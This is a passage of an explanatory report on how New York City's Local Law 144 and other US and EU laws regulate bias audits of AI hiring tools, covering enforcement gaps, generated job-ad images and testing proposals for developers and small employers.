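The hospital group could publish a ratio of 1.00 because the city lets an audit combine different kinds of jobs, so the two gaps cancel. The pymetrics totals similarly hid gaps in individual positions.

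The audit would also miss any effect of the advertisement, because it counts only people who applied. A generated picture of a male doctor may be one reason fewer women did. Among everyone who saw the doctor advertisement, the screener passed 180 men and 84 women, a ratio of 0.47. The law doesn't require an audit of the image generator because it doesn't assess candidates.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms that the law also doesn't cover software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply. A feature like Workday's Fetch, which searches past applicants for people to consider, might therefore need no audit.

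A change of model can also go unnoticed, because the rules limit an audit's age but don't tie it to a version of the software. If the auditor finishes in January and the vendor replaces the underlying model in March, the employer can apparently rely on the January audit until the next January. In Gao and colleagues' tests, one such change reversed which group the model favoured.

### Few employers have published an audit

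*Null Compliance* examined 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting the rest, since an outsider can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law or using software the law doesn't cover.

Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find by early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about ten companies (about 2 per cent) in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies.

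The definition of a covered tool probably explains much of this. The researcher Jacob Metcalf said in NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) that employers have "almost unlimited discretion" to decide whether the law applies to them. Ben Fichter, whose firm had audited tools for a few dozen vendors, said many employers claim an exemption because their tool doesn't entirely replace human decisions. The city first proposed to cover most such tools but narrowed the final rule.

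For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners. They concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime, partly because it leaves key terms unclear.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective in a December 2025 report. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reported that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in that period.

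The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline by calling it with complaints. According to DLA Piper, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt describe one case in which an operator told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving the auditors' independence or the data they used. Nobody has fully investigated them. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison can't show how many other employers should have published one but didn't.

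The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But two complaints in two years are poor evidence of compliance, because applicants who never receive a notice usually don't know that software scored their applications.

According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, the agency agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint instructions, staff training and more help from the city's technology office. It resisted proposals to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations that nobody had reported and to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had found.

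The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day. Enforcement may become stricter under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) describes the department's larger budget, additional staff and new research and analytics division. WilmerHale expects more aggressive investigations and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. However, much of Levine's early work has concerned pricing and subscriptions.

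A City Council bill introduced in May 2026 would create an AI oversight office within the department, with its own complaint portal. The office could recommend enforcement but not impose fines. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees. Neither measure would require auditors to calculate a ratio for each job.

### What other laws ask for

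Most of the later laws rely more on notices, records and liability than on published ratios:

| Law | Main duty | Bias testing | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Audit, publish the ratios, notify applicants | Required every year | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | Notify employees; avoid discriminatory effects | Not required | In force since January 2026 |
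| Connecticut, SB5 | Give applicants and employees a detailed notice | Not required, but can count as evidence | Notices from October 2027 |
| California, employment rules | Avoid discrimination; keep records | Not required, but can count as evidence | In force since October 2025 |
| Colorado, 2024 act as passed | Assess the tool's impact | Part of the assessment | Postponed in 2025 from February to June 2026 |
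| EU AI Act, hiring systems | Manage risks, document and assess the system before sale | Check training and test data for bias | August 2026 in the original act; delay proposed in 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Give information to companies that build on the model | No general test of demographic defaults | Since August 2025 |

The Illinois law bans AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions, even if the effect is unintended, and forbids using zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait. Draft rules would specify what the notices must contain, but the state postponed the rules in June 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

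Connecticut will require the notice to give the tool's trade name, its purpose, and the kinds and sources of data it uses. Someone rejected by several employers could then find out whether those employers all used the same product. Applicants to Workday's customers generally couldn't do this. The trade name wouldn't necessarily identify the underlying model.

California's rules don't specify which bias test an employer should run. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (July 2026) calls the state's requirements increasingly complex.

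Colorado's 2024 act went further than the other state laws in the table. It required both developers and deployers to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In August 2025 legislators delayed the start date to 30 June 2026 to give themselves time to revise the act, so the 2024 text isn't a reliable guide to an employer's current duties.

The EU AI Act classes most hiring software as high-risk and puts the main duties on the company that sells it. The data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". Raman and colleagues point out that an earlier draft did not qualify these requirements, and that what counts as representative still depends on the use. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for hiring systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so vendors need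 to check which date applies.

### Do any of these laws reach generated pictures?

None of these laws sets a standard for who should appear in a generated advertisement or avatar. The EU's high-risk category and California's rules both mention software that targets job advertisements, but they regulate who sees the advertisement. They could still matter indirectly where the picture affects who the software shows the advertisement to, as it did with Facebook's software in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments.

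The Illinois law may come closest to addressing AI-generated pictures in job advertisements. It covers generative AI, and Cunningham and Witt advise employers to include advertising when they list where AI affects employment decisions. But an applicant would have to link the picture to a discriminatory effect, and no study has yet traced a model's default picture to its effect on the people who see it.

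An avatar app like Lensa doesn't make hiring decisions, so the hiring laws don't apply to it. The EU act requires some generated content to be labeled as artificial, but that label doesn't disclose a model's tendency to lighten skin. Raman and colleagues say the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models prioritizes "serious incidents and malfunctions" and gives too little attention to the combined effect of many biased outputs.

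### What developers should study and deployers should test

Raman and colleagues argue that regulators should require companies to gather and share information, not to achieve a set result, such as an impact ratio of 0.8, in every use of a general-purpose model. Their reasons are that a model's fairness depends on how people use it, which its developer often can't foresee, and that researchers can't yet predict how a choice made in training will affect a finished product.

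Developers would study which biases survive later tuning, and what kind of tuning, and how much, would remove them. They would also disclose which companies use their models and for what. A developer that couldn't afford the research would have to disclose enough for outsiders to do it.

Under this proposal, deployers, including vendors, would test the product in its actual setting. They would also disclose what they use it for, how it personalises its answers and, with privacy safeguards, which groups its users belong to.

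Raman and colleagues doubt that developers can simply remove bias at the source. Their example is a model trained never to produce racially discriminatory language. Such a model might be useless for finding old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning a home, because the task requires recognising and repeating that language.

The proposal depends on how reliably bias carries through from a model to the products built on it. The evidence from AuraFlow's expanded prompts and from Bommasani and colleagues' shared text models suggests that it does so sometimes but not always, so testing the developer's model once is useful but not enough.

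The argument from context is stronger for hiring than for pictures. A developer can count who appears when the prompt is "a doctor" without knowing who its customers are or deciding what the right share would be. OpenAI published such counts in March 2025, though only as totals. Raman and colleagues accept that general results like these help the companies that build on a model, so they could reasonably ask developers for results by prompt too.

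They also sort evaluations into eight kinds, based on whether the evaluation takes place before or after release, whether it uses real or artificial data, and whether insiders or outsiders run it. New York's audit mostly fits one kind, an outside check of real data. A paired test uses artificial data and can isolate the effect of a name, which selection rates can't. Incident reports cover problems after release but, like the city's complaint line, miss those that nobody notices.

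### Can a small employer do its own testing?

A clinic with ten employees can't inspect the model behind its résumé screener and probably has no statistician. If the law gives it the same duties as a multinational, it may give up the tool or buy from whichever large vendor offers the most paperwork. Raman and colleagues likewise warn that badly designed rules could strengthen the biggest companies.

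They propose matching the duties to the possible harm and the company's resources. They would consider how serious the decision is, how many people it affects, which groups bear the harm and whether people can avoid the system. The computing power used to train a model would not be enough to set the duties, since even a very simple model can discriminate badly in hiring or lending.

However, if a thousand clinics use the same screener and each is exempt under lighter rules for small employers, nobody may test a product that affects tens of thousands of applicants. It would make more sense to put the main duty on the vendor, as the EU act does for hiring systems. New York puts it on the employer, although vendors can organise a shared audit, which saves each clinic money and provides more data.

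Small employers can do some testing without seeing inside the model. In a paired test with names, the number of pairs needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, d}{g^2}$$

where $g$ is the gap to detect and $d$ is the share of pairs in which the two candidates get different answers. This gives an 80 per cent chance of finding the gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For a gap of 5 percentage points, with different answers in 10 per cent of pairs, the clinic would need about 310 pairs, or 620 résumés. A gap of 2 points would take nearly 2,000 pairs, which is more realistic for the vendor.

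The clinic would need the vendor's permission to run so many invented applicants through the product, and the vendor would need to tell the clinic about any change to the model or its instructions.
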